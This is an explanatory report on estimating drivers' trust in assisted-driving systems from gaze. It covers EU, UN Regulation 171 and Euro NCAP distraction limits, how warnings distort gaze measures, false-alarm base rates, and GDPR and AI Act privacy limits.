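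The hidden driver drove defensively, so no automation failures occurred. The experiment therefore can't show whether drivers on a real road look up more after the car makes a mistake, which is the change a trust estimator would most need to detect.

### What cars must detect in 2026

The EU rule, the UN rule for assisted driving and Euro NCAP's ratings set different limits on how long a driver may look away.

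| Source | When the car must warn | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU distraction rule | After 3.5 seconds looking at the lower cabin at 50 km/h or more, and after 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h | All new vehicles |
| UN Regulation 171, original version | After 5 seconds looking away from areas relevant to driving, above 10 km/h | Level 2 systems approved under it |
| Euro NCAP | After one look of 3 to 4 seconds, or typically 10 seconds of looking away within any 30 | Cars seeking the points |

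The EU limits may be up to 1.5 seconds longer in difficult conditions that the carmaker has declared. Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, criticises the limits on behalf of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation. Mütze sees no sense in allowing longer looks away at lower speeds, where children and cyclists are more likely to be present. At just under 50 km/h, a car travels 83 metres in 6 seconds. Mütze also cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which looking away for more than 2 seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash, and objects that a system meeting only the EU minimum can ignore looks at the dashboard, where many drivers mount their phones.

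UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems". Under the original text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the car prompts the driver to look at the road after she has looked away for 5 seconds. It must strengthen the prompt within 3 more seconds, and prompt her to take control within another 5. If she still doesn't respond, the car must begin its safe-stop procedure no later than 10 seconds after the first stronger prompt, or 18 seconds after she looked away. A driver who lets this happen more than once can't use the system until she restarts the car.

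Later amendments rely even more on gaze. They let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while the system checks that they are looking ahead, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). ETSC objects that a driver can look ahead without thinking about the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) says that Norway's representative feared the changes might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving, and that China's asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The relevant UN committee adopted the amendments anyway in June (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*). Distraction warnings are also spreading beyond the EU. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025) describes a new UN regulation based on the EU's.

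These rules do not assess drivers' trust in automation. Euro NCAP awards its 25 driver-monitoring points for detecting long and short distractions, phone use, impairment, microsleep, sleep and unresponsiveness. UN Regulation 171 requires carmakers to prevent overreliance, but they meet this requirement with clear information and warnings for inattentive drivers, without measuring how much drivers trust the car.

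Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any carmaker infers trust anyway. The EU rule lets carmakers add warnings based on other signs of how a driver is behaving. It also lets only the approval authority and its testers see the list of a system's inputs. A carmaker could therefore use an estimate of trust to time its warnings without buyers knowing, though these rules give it no incentive to do so.

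### When warnings shape gaze

If a car warns drivers who look away, where they look depends on the warnings as well as on their trust in the automation, as Nkusi and colleagues suspected in their simulator study.

Suppose a driver reads when she should be supervising her Level 2 car. Without warnings, she would read for 12 seconds at a time and look at the road for 3, which is 4 glances a minute and a monitoring ratio of 20 per cent. Now suppose the car beeps if she looks away for more than 5 seconds. To avoid the beep, she reads for 5 seconds at a time and looks up for 1, which is 10 glances a minute but a monitoring ratio of only 17 per cent. Although her trust has not changed, an estimator based on glance frequency would show that it had collapsed, and one based on the monitoring ratio would show a slight rise.

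Real systems make it harder to avoid warnings by glancing briefly at the road. UN Regulation 171 requires carmakers to deal with repeated short looks away, for instance by demanding a longer look at the road, which changes the driver's gaze even more. Under Euro NCAP's usual limit of 10 seconds looking away in any 30, a driver who avoids warnings must look at the road at least two-thirds of the time, however much she trusts the car.

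Warnings also cut short the longest looks away, which are the most informative. In Omozik and colleagues' experiment, half the drivers had a longest look away of 4 seconds or more after 11 minutes. With a warning at 3.5 seconds, many of the looks that distinguished one driver from another would have ended at about the same length. An estimator should record a look ended by the warning as "at least 3.5 seconds", just as medical researchers record that a patient still alive at the end of a trial survived at least that long. This avoids recording a false length, but doesn't show how long the driver would have looked away without the warning.

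Another problem is that the original UN rule does not count looking at the dashboard as visual engagement with driving. Nkusi and colleagues found that less trusting drivers looked more at the instrument cluster. A driver who checks the automation there for too long gets the same warning as one who ignores it.

Gaze is probably less distorted at Level 3, because the EU rule allows the distraction warning to switch off while another system does all the driving and has its own suitable driver monitoring. The woman with the novel could then read for as long as she liked between takeover requests, and her looks at the road would be voluntary. But months of beeping in her previous car may have trained her to look up every few seconds.

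A car that acted on its own estimate of a driver's trust would create another feedback loop. Suppose it classifies a driver as overtrusting because she seldom looks up, and tells her to watch the road. She looks up more for a few minutes, so the estimated trust falls and the messages stop, although she may trust the car as much as before. Engineers who judged the messages by this estimate would conclude that the messages had worked. To avoid this, the estimator could ignore gaze for a while after each message or account for the message's known effect on gaze. Engineers would still have to ask drivers about their trust to check whether the messages changed it.

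### How many alarms would be right

If few drivers overtrust their cars, even a fairly accurate detector of overtrust would give mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 per cent of drivers overtrust their cars, and a detector correctly classifies 80 per cent of those who do and 80 per cent of those who don't. Among 1,000 drivers, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 180.

| | Overtrusting drivers | Other drivers |
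|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 180 |
| No alarm | 20 | 720 |

Only 80 of the 260 alarms, or 31 per cent, are correct. The absence of an alarm is more reliable, because only 20 of the 740 drivers who trigger no alarm, under 3 per cent, overtrust the car.

Assuming 80 per cent accuracy is also optimistic, because Wang and colleagues' classifier found only 51 per cent of overtrust cases. If a detector found that share and still gave false alarms to 20 per cent of the other drivers, only 22 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Euro NCAP asks carmakers for their systems' true positive rate, the share of real cases that a system catches, but for a rare state such as overtrust the false alarm rate matters more. If a detector caught every overtrusting driver but still gave alarms to 20 per cent of the rest, 36 per cent of its alarms would be correct. If it caught only 80 per cent but gave alarms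 to 5 per cent of the rest, 64 per cent would be correct.

False alarms also accumulate. If the car made a fresh judgement every ten minutes and its errors were independent, a driver with well-calibrated trust would have a 74 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in an hour (1 − 0.8⁶). Requiring two alarms in a row would help, but less than this calculation suggests, because a driver who habitually keeps their eyes down will trigger the same mistake each time. Irritated drivers can also switch off the EU's distraction warning, although it comes back on the next time they start the car. According to ntv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026), the beeping already annoys car testers. Euro NCAP can withhold points for a feature that causes serious problems of this kind.

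### What a car could safely do with an estimate

Whether a car should act on an uncertain alarm depends on what the action does to each group. Let p be the probability that an alarm is correct, B the benefit of the action to an overtrusting driver and H the harm to anyone else. Acting is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

With p at 31 per cent, the benefit has to be at least 2.25 times the harm.

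Euro NCAP's rules for distraction already include an action that would pass this test. When a driver looks away from the road, the car must make its collision warning or emergency braking more sensitive within a second, so that it acts at least 0.2 seconds earlier. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 5.6 metres in that time. A driver who was paying attention gets at worst an unnecessary warning. For long looks at the mirrors or instruments, a car earns points only for this kind of adjustment and not for a distraction warning, which is sensible because the driver may have a good reason to look there.

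Stronger actions are harder to justify. Switching off the automation would hand control to a driver who is reading and, if the alarm is right, less likely to expect the handover. A message meant to reduce trust may make a driver whose trust was about right trust the automation too little. Encouraging drivers who often look at the road to relax would be even worse at Level 2, where they must watch the road.

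Many useful responses don't require an estimate of trust. If the driver has not looked at the left mirror since a lorry appeared there, the car can warn her about the lorry, and the warning helps whether she overtrusts the car or was just absorbed in her book. An estimate of trust would help most with decisions that can wait, such as whether to explain, once she has parked, that the car cannot deal with roadworks. The car could also use a gaze-based alarm to decide when to ask her for a quick trust rating, which is more specific than gaze. Roughly two of every three such questions would go to drivers who didn't need them, but they would bother drivers little if the car asked them rarely and at quiet moments.

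### Privacy and consent

The EU's distraction rule makes cameras compulsory but limits what data they may use and keep. The system may film the driver's face but must work without biometric data that identifies a person. It may continuously record and retain only the data it needs, within what the rule calls a closed loop. Under the parent law, Regulation 2019/2144, third parties may never have access to the data, and the system must delete it immediately after processing. ntv reports that even data-protection advocates are satisfied.

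These limits would hinder a trust estimator that adjusts for a driver's habits, because it has to recognise her from one journey to the next. The distraction system is not allowed to identify her or keep her history. Carmakers could have the estimator learn her habits afresh on every journey, which would make it less accurate. They could also build a separate system around the driver's profile on her phone or key, but that system would need its own legal basis.

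The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, would apply to such a profile, because a gaze record that a company can link to a particular driver is personal data. The record has special protection as biometric data only if the company processes it to identify someone. An inference about the driver's health, for instance from her drowsiness, would also have special protection. The GDPR limits the reuse of data for new purposes, so a carmaker could not simply use safety recordings to sell insurance.

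Consent is a weak safeguard here because buyers can't choose a new car without the monitoring, and someone who borrows a car may never see its privacy settings. A stored estimate of trust could also be used against the driver. After a crash, an insurer might present a high score as proof that she was careless, although the score is an error-prone guess about her attitude. Deleting the estimate when the journey ends would avoid most of this risk.

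The EU's AI Act may also apply. It regulates systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, even if the data does not identify anyone. Its examples of emotions include anger and excitement but not trust, and it excludes physical states such as fatigue. It is therefore unclear whether estimating trust counts as inferring an emotion. Software that predicts from gaze whether a driver intends to brake or steer, such as Wu and colleagues', fits the wording about intentions more closely. However, the Act leaves most requirements for AI safety components in cars to vehicle law.

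The AI Act's clearest limit is its ban on systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. If trust counted as an emotion, a haulage company could probably defend a trust monitor that triggered a lorry's collision warnings earlier, but it would find it much harder to defend one that ranked its drivers for promotion.
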